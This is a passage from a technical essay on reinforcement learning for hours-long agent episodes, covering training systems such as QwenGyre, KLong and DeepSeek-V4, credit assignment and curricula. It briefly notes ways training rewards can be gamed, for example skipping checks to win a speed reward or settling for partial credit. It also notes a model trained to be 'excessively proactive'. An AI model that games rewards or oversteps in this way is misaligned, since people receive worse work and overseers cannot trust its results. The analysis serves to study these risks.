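Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 20, 25 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 76 steps in total. A fourth sub-agent that also took 30 steps would raise the total to 106 and leave the critical steps at 31. Token use would still rise roughly in proportion to total steps, because the fourth sub-agent would write its own text and read its own material. The limit encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, but it doesn't discourage adding sub-agents that take no more steps than the slowest existing one.

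On broad searches, Agent Swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its score for finding the right items, which penalizes both missing and wrong ones, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026) reports a larger gain on BrowseComp, from 60.6 to 78.4 per cent, and notes that separate contexts also keep any one agent's window from overflowing. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of extra context from that of extra computation.

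Parallel agents also make episode length harder to report. The episode in the example with three sub-agents could be reported as 31 steps, which better reflects how long it took, or as 76, which better reflects the total work. The reward could make only the orchestrator's own steps more or less likely, and those were a small share of either figure.

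## 2026: episodes that last for hours

Once summaries and sub-agents let episodes exceed the context window, running time became the harder limit. A rollout that runs for hours can leave hundreds of GPUs idle, lose its work when a machine fails, or reach its deadline before the task is finished. Several laboratories built training software to address these problems in 2026, and their descriptions of it provide much of the public evidence on hour-long episodes.

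### GLM-5: learning without waiting

*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Its RL tasks included more than 10,000 software-engineering problems in nine programming languages, as well as terminal work and difficult web searches. Waiting for the slowest rollouts would leave most of the hardware idle here too.

Zhipu's software divides the GPUs into two groups. One generates rollouts continuously. When enough have finished, the other uses them to update the model, and sends the new weights to the first group every few updates. A long rollout can therefore begin under one version of the model and end under a later one, as in Kimi k1.5 and ASearcher.

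The usual correction for this mismatch weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it. Working out the old probability afterwards would mean storing many past versions of a very large model. Zhipu's software instead records the probability at the moment of writing and computes

r = π(a | s) / π_rollout(a | s)

where π is the current model and π_rollout is whichever version wrote the token. If r falls outside a fixed band around 1, the token drops out of the update. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.30 now. Then r is 1.5, and a band from 0.8 to 1.3 would exclude it. The software also has to keep the exact tokens, because turning the finished text back into tokens can divide it differently and attach a probability to the wrong piece.

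The software also discards a whole rollout if its oldest part came from a model version that was too many updates old. It does the same when a rollout failed because the sandbox crashed, since a crash doesn't reflect the model's ability. If more than half of a group's rollouts remain, the software fills the gaps with copies of the valid ones, and otherwise it discards the whole group.

Both rules make sense, but they probably affect long episodes most, since those have more time to become outdated or crash. *GLM-5* doesn't give the age threshold, the share of rollouts lost to these rules, or a typical rollout length for agent training.

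### KLong: two hours, then four, then six

Another way to handle very long tasks is to stop attempts early at first. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning papers. The model reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, without access to the paper's original code repository. A judge model scores the code against a detailed list of criteria. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which the team considered too long for RL on complete attempts.

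The model first learned by imitation from thousands of long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These runs didn't fit in the context window, so the software cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each. RL came next, with a time limit of two hours, then four, then six. At the limit, the software stopped the rollout and the judge scored whatever code existed.

| Stage | Score on PaperBench |
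|---|---|
| Before imitating long runs | 38.63 |
| After imitating long runs | 55.92 |
| RL, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| RL, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| RL, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. It also raised the average length of a test run from 1.52 hours to 8.88, and from about 115 turns to 733. So before RL began, the model's average test run was longer than the time limit for any of its later RL episodes.

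The six-hour stage brought the largest gain from RL, but this is weak evidence that longer episodes help. If each stage continued from the one before, as described in the method, the six-hour model had also trained the most. A fairer test would have kept training one copy of the model on two-hour episodes for the same number of updates.

The training and test papers may also overlap. PaperBench uses papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the training papers came from ICML and two other conferences over five years. The description of the filtering covers quality and impact but includes no step that removes PaperBench's papers. RL helped less on other benchmarks. After RL, the model solved ten more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and one more of the 48 in Terminal-Bench Hard.

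The fixed time limit also meant that rollouts that started together ended together, so the judge received them all at once while the machines that generate rollouts sat idle. Liu and colleagues started the next round's rollouts during judging and carried unfinished ones into the following round.

### DeepSeek-V4: why restarting a rollout is not neutral

DeepSeek's GPU cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, and hardware failures are common at that scale. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would bias the training data toward short responses, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption.

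Suppose a model is equally likely to choose a one-hour approach or a four-hour approach, and each hour carries a 20 per cent chance of interruption. The short approach finishes without interruption 80 per cent of the time, and the long one 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If the software restarts every interrupted rollout from scratch until an attempt finishes, about 66 per cent of the finished rollouts will be short. The model then learns mostly from short rollouts, even though nobody has penalised length and the long approach may be just as good.

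DeepSeek solves this by saving each token as soon as the model generates it. When an urgent job takes over, the software also saves the model's working memory of the text, so that generation can resume where it stopped. After a serious hardware failure, the software rebuilds that memory from the saved tokens. Restarting with the same random seed could also remove the bias if the software were fully deterministic, but the model would have to generate all the text again.

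Saving the text isn't enough to resume an agent's episode after an interruption, because rerunning a command that adds a line to a file would add a second line. DeepSeek's sandbox system therefore logs every command and its result, and the training software reads the earlier results from the log instead of repeating the commands. One cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

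Very long rollouts also take up a lot of memory during the update. DeepSeek separates a small description of each rollout from the bulky per-token data. The software can shuffle and arrange the whole batch using only the descriptions, then load the per-token data in small portions and release it after use.

DeepSeek built this system to handle sequences of up to a million tokens, but the typical training episode may have been much shorter. The paper's limits of 500 steps and 512,000 tokens for coding agents apply to its benchmark tests.

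### Rubrics in place of tests

Longer episodes can produce work that no program can check, such as a research report. For such tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model when it trained V4. It wrote rubrics, lists of what a good result should contain, and had a generative reward model assess the rollouts against them. A generative reward model can write out its reasoning before it gives a score.

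In this arrangement, the model being trained also acts as the judge. DeepSeek used RL to improve the model's judging and its ordinary work together, and says this made scoring robust with only a small set of human annotations.

The judge may miss the same errors as the author. If the model wrongly classifies a statistical method as suitable for a dataset, it may use the method and then score that choice as correct. The human annotations should catch some of these errors, but the description includes no error rate for the judge and no comparison with an independent one. The claim needs stronger evidence because DeepSeek had seen in R1's training that a model's helpfulness score can rise while its programming gets worse.

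Zhipu took a more cautious approach in GLM-5's general training, which covers writing and conversation. It combined fixed rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models. In its experience, conventional reward models give steadier scores than generative ones but are easier to exploit.

### Kimi K3: pausing the computer along with the model

When training Kimi k1.5, Moonshot could set aside an unfinished response and continue it in the next iteration, because it only had to store text. Moonshot did the same for agents when training Kimi K3 (July 2026). The abstract of the model's technical report describes "million-token agentic RL with persistent rollout and sandbox states".

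*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter article on the report, explains the procedure. Generation stops once a set fraction of the rollouts has finished. The software freezes the unfinished rollouts, updates the model on the finished ones, and resumes the frozen ones in the next iteration. The update includes a penalty on each token to limit the damage from mixing versions of the model.

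Freezing a rollout also means freezing its computer, including open files and running programs. Moonshot gives each agent a small virtual machine. An earlier setup used containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, and had crashed when agents behaved aggressively. Saving a virtual machine takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49. A paused machine uses no processor time or memory, which matters because a sandbox can spend about 98 per cent of its lifetime waiting for the model.

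The software can also copy a machine. When a rollout ends, the grader runs the tests in a disposable copy so they can't alter the original. Training and evaluation together used 51 million sandboxes built from 1.5 million different starting images, or about 34 per image.

Moonshot used length limits to produce different levels of reasoning effort, much as DeepSeek did. Each problem had a token budget, and a rollout that exceeded it got a reward of −1. Moonshot began RL with the largest budget, then lowered it to produce the models that reason less.

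Moonshot says that K3's training particularly emphasized long, challenging tasks, and that this emphasis made the model excessively proactive. The public accounts mention that the system can support a million tokens of context, but they don't give the average length of a training episode.

### QwenGyre: sixteen attempts at a repository

Alibaba published actual durations in September 2026. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training Qwen models on tasks that last for hours, such as building a complete code repository from a written specification. The models worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which runs commands, compacts full histories and starts sub-agents.

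Alibaba's software sits between the harness and the model and records every call. It leaves the harness unchanged because Alibaba wanted the model to train in the same kind of software that people use it with. As a result, Alibaba has no general way to save a running harness and resume it later. If the model stops answering, the harness may stall or time out, and the rollout fails for a reason unrelated to the model's decisions.

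Alibaba runs 16 rollouts for each task, which it calls a query. When they end, a separate model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scores the code using independently written tests. Advantages are calculated relative to the group of 16, so the group can't be used for training until every rollout in it has ended. One update uses 32 groups, or 512 rollouts.

| | Qwen 3.6 122B | Qwen 3.8 2.4T |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 122 billion | 2.4 trillion |
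| Mean time per rollout | 1.93 hours | Not stated |
| Mean time per query (longest of 16 rollouts) | 2.96 hours | Not stated |
| Queries lasting at least four hours | 9.51% | 61.1% |
| Tokens per rollout | Shown only as a chart | 700,000 |

For the smaller model, waiting for the slowest of 16 rollouts adds about an hour to the average. The larger model timed out more often, even though Alibaba had given it a longer time limit. Its figure of 61.1 per cent covers only queries with complete duration records, and in 38.2 per cent of these, the longest rollout ended at the overall limit. The durations therefore partly reflect Alibaba's time limit, and some tasks would have taken longer without it.

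Wang and colleagues don't say which of two counting methods gives the figure of 700,000 tokens, and the choice could change it a great deal. Their figure of around a million tokens for this class of task counts the same context again each time the model rereads it, while their chart for the smaller model counts shared text only once.

### Moving GPUs between acting and learning

There are two common ways to share GPUs between generating rollouts and updating the model. In the first, all the GPUs generate rollouts and then all of them train, so a few slow rollouts can delay training on every GPU. In the second, each job has its own fixed set of GPUs, and the GPUs used for training sit idle for hours between batches.

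QwenGyre divides the GPUs into cells that can switch jobs independently. At the start, every cell generates. As rollouts finish, the remaining ones need fewer GPUs, and cells move to training one at a time. The rule for releasing a cell is

w ≤ C − c

where w is the number of rollouts still queued or running, C is the number that the generating cells can handle, and c is the share of one cell. The smaller model had eight cells with room for 144 rollouts each, so C began at 1,152. The first cell could leave once no more than 1,008 rollouts remained, and the second at 864. There must also be enough finished groups to train on.

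When a cell leaves, the software redirects its model calls to another cell. The harness and files stay in place, so the agent continues its work. Switching a cell takes 8.5 seconds in one direction and 3.5 in the other, which is negligible compared with a two-hour rollout. The first cell to switch holds the main copy of the weights. Later cells copy those weights, process a share of the batch, and return their results to the first cell, which updates the weights.

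A comparison of speed is fair only if every method learns from equally recent data, since using old rollouts is an easy way to avoid waiting. Wang and colleagues measure the average number of updates between sending out a task and learning from it:

mean delay = φ + (μ − 1)/2

Here μ is the number of updates before the generating GPUs receive new weights, and φ is the number of extra batches sent out in advance. With μ = 3 and φ = 0.5, the mean delay is 1.5 updates. The team set the same target for every method.

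| Method | Time for 48 updates of Qwen 3.8 |
|---|---|
| Separate, fixed sets of GPUs | 134.55 hours |
| All GPUs switching together | 91.47 hours |
| QwenGyre | 75.42 hours |

Most queries took at least four hours, but QwenGyre averaged one update every 1.6 hours because many rollouts ran at once and some started before the previous batch was done. Training scores were about the same under all three methods.

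Simply moving GPUs to generation, the slower job, did not help. In a test with the smaller model and fixed sets of GPUs for generation and training, moving half the training machines to generation increased the time for 12 updates from 25.1 to 27.0 hours. Rollouts tend to finish in bursts, and the remaining training machines took longer to process each burst.

### One rollout with ten branches

The paper describes in detail one rollout in which the task was to build a nine-package Python toolkit for data analysis. The main agent tried to start four sub-agents at once, but the harness allowed only two. Later, one sub-agent stopped partway through. A test run then reported no failures, with 259 tests run and one skipped, but a separate check could not find several of the packages. The main agent started another sub-agent to redo the interrupted part.

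This rollout contained 636 model calls and ten trajectories. Two sets of trajectories shared long opening sections, because the harness had requested a summary and then continued from it. Training on all ten as independent samples would count the shared text more than once. It would also give a rollout with many sub-agents more influence than one in which the main agent did everything.

QwenGyre stores the calls as a tree, in which shared text appears once. It then selects up to five trajectories per rollout, starting with the main agent's work, followed by the main agent's summaries, the sub-agents' work and the sub-agents' summaries. Every selected trajectory gets the advantage of the whole rollout. Sub-agents can therefore learn too, unlike in Moonshot's Agent Swarm, which trained only the orchestrator. However, each sub-agent also gets credit or blame for what other agents did.

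Including the sub-agents in training seems to have helped. Over 42 updates with the smaller model, training on only one main trajectory gave lower scores and larger, less stable updates. Training on five trajectories did as well as training on all of them and cut the computing time for learning by about a quarter.

The method averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout, so every rollout counts equally. This solves the problem of extra branches but brings back GRPO's division by length, which may train a model to produce long failures rather than short ones. Wang and colleagues don't test whether their method had this effect.

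### Credit for unfinished work

In R1's training, a response that ran out of tokens before giving an answer scored zero for accuracy. That rule would discard a lot of information in a four-hour coding task. Suppose that at the deadline one rollout has seven of nine packages working and another has two. If both score zero, the model can't learn from the difference between them.

When a rollout reaches the harness's time limit, QwenGyre scores whatever is in the workspace. The reward depends on how much of the work is good, with no separate penalty for running out of time. The smaller model reached the limit in 6.25 per cent of rollouts, and training used those scores like any others.

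An overall time limit also applies, which includes grading. A rollout that reaches it without a valid score is dropped from training. Only 0.87 per cent of the smaller model's rollouts did so. The share was higher for the larger model, and if the same rule applied, training lost some of the longest rollouts. Short rollouts would then make up too much of the data, a problem similar to the one DeepSeek warned about. The paper doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

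When the grading software crashes, QwenGyre grades the same saved work again instead of assigning a zero, and leaves the rollout out of training if it never gets a valid score. It does assign a zero in rare cases where a rollout left nothing to grade, for example because the software could not download the starting image. That zero doesn't reflect the model's performance, but it lowers the group's average and makes the other rollouts look slightly better than they were.

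### What the benchmark gain shows

Over the 48 updates, Qwen 3.8's score on NL2RepoBench, which tests building repositories from written specifications, rose from 52.5 to 58.5 per cent. This is good evidence that RL can work with episodes of this length, but Alibaba did not train a second copy on shorter tasks, so the result doesn't show that long episodes were necessary.

Alibaba made its own training tasks for this benchmark and the two others in the paper, rather than training on the test questions. But the paper reports no check for overlap between the training tasks and the benchmark, such as shared repositories, specifications or tests, so some of the six-point gain might come from familiar projects. The training tasks were also of the same kind as the benchmark's, so the result can't show how much the model improved at other kinds of long work.

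### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

These figures come from laboratories, most of them Chinese, that publish detailed training reports. OpenAI has described some of what its agents trained on, but its announcements of codex-1, deep research and GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max do not give the number of turns, tokens or hours in a training episode.

The episode lengths used to train OpenAI's newer models, Anthropic's current Claude models and Google DeepMind's current Gemini models are best treated as unknown. Anthropic gave a clear figure in 2022, at most 128 tokens per reply, but it can't be used to estimate the episode length for a coding agent four years later. Companies that sell agents for long jobs probably don't train them only on short ones, but that is a guess based on their products.

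### Long runs outside training

The run times that companies advertise for their models are not training episode lengths. OpenAI's runs of more than 24 hours and Kimi K3's 48-hour chip design took place outside training, and a model can keep working for much longer than it ever did in training.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a model on rollouts that had to fit in a context window of 262,144 tokens. The model was then tested on several benchmarks, including one with an eight-hour limit and another, SWE-Marathon, whose projects were larger and longer than anything in its training.

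Outsiders can also set up such runs. In a comparison published with Kimi K3, each model, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol, had up to 24 hours to speed up a set of GPU programs. This limit was part of the test, so it gives no information about how Anthropic or OpenAI trained those models.

METR's time horizons are even less directly related to episode length, although they are also measured in minutes and hours. METR gives a model tasks whose length for a skilled person is known or estimated. It then finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a given rate, such as 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon may need only 30 minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours.

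A model's horizon can also grow while its training episodes stay the same length. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. It will complete a chain of 69 steps about half the time, since 0.99⁶⁹ is roughly 0.5. If better pretraining raises its accuracy to 99.5 per cent per step, it can complete 138 steps equally often. Assuming each step takes a person the same time, its horizon has doubled, even if its RL episodes are no longer than before.

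## Learning from one grade after a long episode

Compounding errors limit how much a model can learn from long tasks, as well as how often it can finish them. The model in the earlier example, which gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time and a 500-step task about 0.7 per cent of the time. Most groups of 16 rollouts of the 500-step task therefore contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them.

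| | 100 steps, 99% per step | 500 steps, 99% per step | 500 steps, 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rollout succeeds | 37% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | 99.9% | 10% | 74% |
| Average rollouts per success | 3 | 152 | 12 |
| Information in one pass-or-fail grade | 0.95 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.41 bits |

At two hours per rollout, the 152 rollouts needed for one success total about 300 hours of running time. The last column shows that halving the starting model's error rate makes useful groups about seven times as common, so better pretraining or a round of imitation can make RL practical on a task where it otherwise would not be.

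### Little information and a lot of noise

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the result is nearly always a failure. If the 500-step episode in the middle column took 700,000 tokens, the model would write about 12 million tokens for each bit of feedback. The philosopher Toby Ord compares RL with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an article for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model gets a token's worth of information from every token. In RL on machine-checked tasks, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a grade.

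Counting bits probably makes RL look worse than it is, because much of the information in pretraining is about which of several equally good words an author happened to pick, while a grade is about whether the work succeeded. Still, a single grade can't identify one wrong step among 500, because that takes about nine bits.

Group-relative methods give every step in a rollout the same advantage. In the 500-step example, a failed rollout contains about five wrong steps and 495 right ones, and all 500 get the same negative advantage. The correlation between getting one particular step right and passing the whole task is about 0.08 for 100 steps and 0.008 for 500. The number of rollouts needed to detect a correlation grows roughly with the inverse of its square, so detecting whether that step mattered takes almost 90 times as many rollouts when the task is five times as long.

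The policy gradient also gets noisier as episodes get longer. Each step adds its own term to the gradient, and the random parts of those terms add up, while the episode still gets only one grade. General Reasoning, a London company that works on long-episode RL, lists this growth in gradient variance among its main technical problems, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a talk by the company.

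RL can work on long episodes because the same weights produce every step. If reading error messages helps, the evidence for it builds up across turns, rollouts and tasks, so a model doesn't have to learn to do it separately on turn 40 and on turn 300.

### Errors are not independent

The 99 per cent example assumes that the error rate stays the same however long the task is. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tests this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The longer task made Qwen3-8B worse at the same 24 steps. It got them right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 24 more steps to do.

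Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, found a larger gap. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.8 per cent of single school mathematics problems. With independent errors, it should have solved about 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains. It solved 35.1 per cent. They model the chance of still being right after problem j as

sⱼ = p σⱼ sⱼ₋₁

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is the reliability of everything that only a chain requires, such as carrying the right number forward. With two problems, the figures imply a σ of about 0.51, so the model lost about as much from linking the problems as it would have lost from a coin toss.

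Unlike these chains, coding agents can often notice a mistake and undo it. A wrong edit on turn 12 doesn't ruin the task if a failing test reveals it on turn 20. The example therefore understates how much errors build up and overstates the harm from a single error. Which of these matters more probably varies by task.

### Varying only the length

Long tasks are usually also harder, so when training fails on them, the cause could be either the length or the difficulty. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, separated the two by using tasks that had the same decision rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in how many actions a solution took. In Sudoku, for example, an agent filled in one cell at a time, so a puzzle with more empty cells took more actions.

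Longer episodes alone made training unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to both problems described above: successful long episodes are hard to find by chance, and a failure at the end penalizes the correct moves before it. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary of the study, reports that training collapsed at the levels with 20 to 30 empty cells but not at the shorter ones.

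Letting the agent bundle several moves into one action and splitting the task into subgoals both helped, and both reduced the number of decisions before a grade. Agents trained this way also did better on tasks longer than any they had trained on. WisPaper gives the example of a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could still solve puzzles with 45. The agents didn't generalize as well to puzzles that needed a solving technique they had not seen.

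This is good evidence that length alone can break training. It is weaker evidence about large laboratories' runs, because a Sudoku has only one solution and a wrong entry is unambiguous, whereas a programming task can have many correct solutions.

Another Sudoku experiment suggests that equal credit is part of the cause. In *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), agents trained with GRPO took more unnecessary turns as training went on, as would be expected if a successful rollout also reinforces its unnecessary turns. Agents trained with the alternative method stayed close to the shortest solution. That method changes the model's weights slightly, runs complete episodes and judges the change by their outcomes, so it doesn't divide credit among actions. *Agentic ESOpt* cautions that these measurements don't completely prove the cause.

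### Starting with short chains

Motwani and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to solve long chains of problems from short problems alone. In one of their chains, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which makes $10. Betty's wallet costs ten times that amount, and after her savings and her family's gifts she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. Only the final answer, 1,040, is graded, although a mistake in Weng's pay would carry through to every later step.

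Training started with single problems, then moved to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 steps at each length.

| Problems in the chain | Before RL | After RL on shorter chains only | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

The third column shows why the order matters. By the time the model first trained on five-problem chains, its success rate on them had already risen from 3.6 to 9.2 per cent. If all chains were equally hard, the share of 16-rollout groups with at least one success would have risen from 44 to 79 per cent. Training only on five-problem chains did not improve performance on long chains, and neither did training on a random mix of lengths with the same amount of compute.

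Motwani and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that a curriculum needs exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length chains from the start. For example, suppose an untrained model gets each of ten steps right half the time, so it completes the whole chain about once in 1,024 attempts. If the curriculum instead adds one step at a time, after the model has mastered the earlier ones, the model succeeds about half the time at each new length. The number of attempts needed to find successes then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, instead of doubling with each one.

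The proof assumes that skills learned on short chains carry over to longer ones, and that short versions of the task exist. It is easy to cut a chain of arithmetic problems after the second one, but less clear what a two-step version of migrating a company's database would be. The experiment was also small, and even after the curriculum the model failed nine out of ten five-problem chains.

### When difficulty grows more slowly

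*Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the training required grows less steeply with length. Its software, ScaleLogic, generates logic puzzles with a chosen proof depth D. The model gets facts, rules and several possible conclusions, and has to pick the only conclusion that follows. ScaleLogic makes each wrong option by building a valid proof and then breaking one of its starting assumptions, so the model can't spot the right answer from its position or style.

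The number of training steps T that a model needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy followed

T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.04 for puzzles with only "if-then" rules and rose to 2.60 for puzzles that also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training in the simplest logic and about six times as much in the most expressive. A curriculum further reduced the amount of training needed.

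Both figures are far below the exponential growth in the 99 per cent example. One likely reason is that a model guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options passes a quarter of the time, so nearly every group of 16 contains both successes and failures. Lucky guesses add noise, but they prevent long stretches in which every advantage is zero. A coding agent can't get a repository working by guessing among four options, so I don't expect the same exponents for coding agents.

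### Shorter limits, bundled actions and subgoals

Each remedy for these problems also affects whether the late results of an early action still count. A curriculum that gradually lengthens the chain still counts them, because by the last stage the grade covers the full task. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) applies the same idea to agents, starting with short interactions and gradually allowing longer ones. Across 27 tasks, its agents matched or beat commercial models such as OpenAI's o3.

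A curriculum over time limits is different because it can't penalize a shortcut that causes trouble only after the current limit. Liu and colleagues raised KLong's limit from two hours to four and then six, so a shortcut that would cause trouble in hour five could lower the grade only in the last stage, and one that would cause trouble in hour eight never could.

Bundling moves into one action doesn't change the final grade, so distant results still count in full, but the agent can't see the effect of the first move before it makes the second. Subgoals are riskier if each has its own reward and nothing checks the finished whole. A software module, for example, can pass its own tests and still have a design that makes the next module impossible to write, whereas a correctly completed block in Sudoku stays correct.

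Cutting off the return after H steps assumes that nothing later would change the best decision. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs formal cases in which this assumption fails and no amount of data can correct the resulting error. The paper studies learning from a fixed dataset, but the assumption is the same when an agent collects its own data.

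### Partial credit

Partial credit makes a single final grade more informative. Suppose the 500-step task consists of ten independent 50-step parts, and the model completes each part about 60 per cent of the time. Typical rollouts then finish four to eight parts, and a group of 16 almost always contains better and worse attempts. QwenGyre gives partial credit for unfinished repositories.

The grade still comes at the end, so an early mistake that breaks six parts loses the credit for all six. But partial credit changes the goal. A program with nine of ten parts working may be useless to the person who asked for it, and a model that earns 0.9 for it has less incentive to finish the hardest part.

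### MiniMax's Forge

MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes the RL system used to train the company's M2.5 model. The system handled contexts of up to 200,000 tokens and rollouts that took from seconds to hours. MiniMax calls assigning credit to particular tokens at that length "mathematically precarious" and combines several rewards to make the task easier.

Some rewards arrive during the episode, such as penalties for mixing languages or for particular errors in tool calls. MiniMax also rewards a rollout for finishing quickly compared with others, which encourages the agent to run tools and sub-agents in parallel. It then uses the *reward-to-go*, which credits each action only with the rewards that come after it:

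Ĝₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Suppose a bad tool call on step 10 earns a reward of -0.1 and the task succeeds on step 100 for a reward of 1. A method that gives every step the total reward would credit each with 0.9. Reward-to-go counts only the rewards from a step onward, so steps 1 to 10 get 0.9 and later steps, which can't have caused the bad call, get 1.0. This removes some noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average. If the only reward is a final grade, every step has the same reward-to-go and the method makes no difference.

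The final outcome still affects the credit given to the first step, provided that the smaller rewards don't outweigh it. The speed reward is the main concern because an extra check takes time. If the tests would miss a bug that the check would have caught, a rollout that skips the check scores higher. MiniMax gives no separate results for each reward, so it isn't clear how much any of them helped.

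A late grade also has no effect if the trainer doesn't wait for it. MiniMax lets the trainer take any finished rollout from a window at the front of the queue, to limit the bias towards short tasks and the idle time. With 1,000 rollouts in the queue and a window of 300, the trainer can take rollouts 2 to 300 while the first is still running, but it can't take number 301 until the first is done.

### Value functions

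A value function offers finer credit than any of these methods, at least in principle. The advantage of an action is roughly the change in the estimated return:

Aₜ ≈ rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the estimated chance of success is 0.4 before the agent opens a file and 0.6 afterwards, opening the file gets +0.2, even if the rollout later fails for another reason. In the earlier group of bug fixes, the ten turns that rollout A wasted in the wrong module would get about zero or less instead of +0.75.

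Accurate estimates are hard to get. *SPPO*, a Microsoft paper on long reasoning, describes PPO's token-by-token credit assignment as unstable over long chains of thought and says the value model takes a prohibitive amount of memory. It also notes the extra compute GRPO needs to attempt each task repeatedly. CompactionRL avoids these repeated attempts by keeping a value function.

General Reasoning wants value functions for another reason. If an episode takes weeks, the trainer can update the model before the episode ends by using the current estimate in place of the final grade. ZenML reports that the company accepts some bias in return. Distant outcomes then affect training only as far as the value function can predict them. If a database design always fails in week three but no training episode has yet run that long, the estimate won't reflect the failure, and training may reward the design.

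### On-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4

Another approach is to train one set of models on the long-episode reward and release a different model. DeepSeek did this with V4. It first trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using examples and then GRPO. In earlier models in the series, the next step was a mixed RL stage that covered several areas together. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists into the released model.

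At each token of the student model's own rollout, training reduces the difference between its next-token probabilities and a specialist's:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL( π_student ‖ π_specialist,ᵢ )

Each weight wᵢ sets how much specialist i counts. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose that after reading an error message, the student gives "edit" a probability of 0.6 and "test" 0.4, while the coding specialist gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

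0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38

and reducing it makes "test" more likely. The student gets this correction at once, without waiting to find out whether the task succeeds. A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student happened to write. Here it would give −1.10 for "edit" or +0.69 for "test", depending on chance. DeepSeek found that such estimates were noisy and often made training unstable, so it compares the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save memory, it stores each specialist's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

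Distant outcomes affect the released model only through the specialists. If RL taught the coding specialist to run the tests before editing because edits without tests tended to fail an hour later, the student can learn the habit without receiving that grade. But if the student's rollout fails because of a weakness that the specialist shares, the distillation loss doesn't reflect the failure. This stage also has no episodes in the RL sense, because no return covers the student's rollout, so a published rollout length would not show the span over which any reward applied.

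In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with GRPO on simulated crafting tasks such as Fantasy Alchemy and Livestock Farming, controlling both task length and what the model had seen in pretraining. Distillation worked under a wider range of conditions than GRPO, especially when tasks were long or the pretraining data contained poor solutions. They attribute this to distillation's steadier updates, since a single final grade pushes the model in both right and wrong directions.

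The advantage depends on having an ideal teacher. When the teacher and student had learned different recipes, distillation could damage what the student had learned without fully replacing it. Teachers with completely conflicting behaviors caused severe forgetting. The specialist teachers also still need training, so distillation moves the problem of the single late grade to them without solving it.

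### Lambert's and Ord's doubts

In a mid-2025 essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert was slightly pessimistic about episodes of 1 million to 100 million tokens. He thought the work would come to resemble complex robotics, where training a whole system end to end with RL is not the leading method. Harder tasks also allow fewer parallel attempts. He read OpenAI's description of deep research as a sign that laboratories were using RL to improve models at the individual parts of a long job, then relying on prompts and longer running times for the rest.

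That may have been true of OpenAI, which hasn't published enough to tell. As a forecast for the field, it looks too pessimistic by late 2026. Alibaba trained a model by grading the final state of whole repositories after rollouts of about 700,000 tokens, and the model improved. Sandboxes made it possible to run 16 attempts at each task in parallel. Lambert himself had given the best reason to expect this result. Researchers once thought that mathematics and programming would need rewards for intermediate steps, but simple grades on the outcome worked better.

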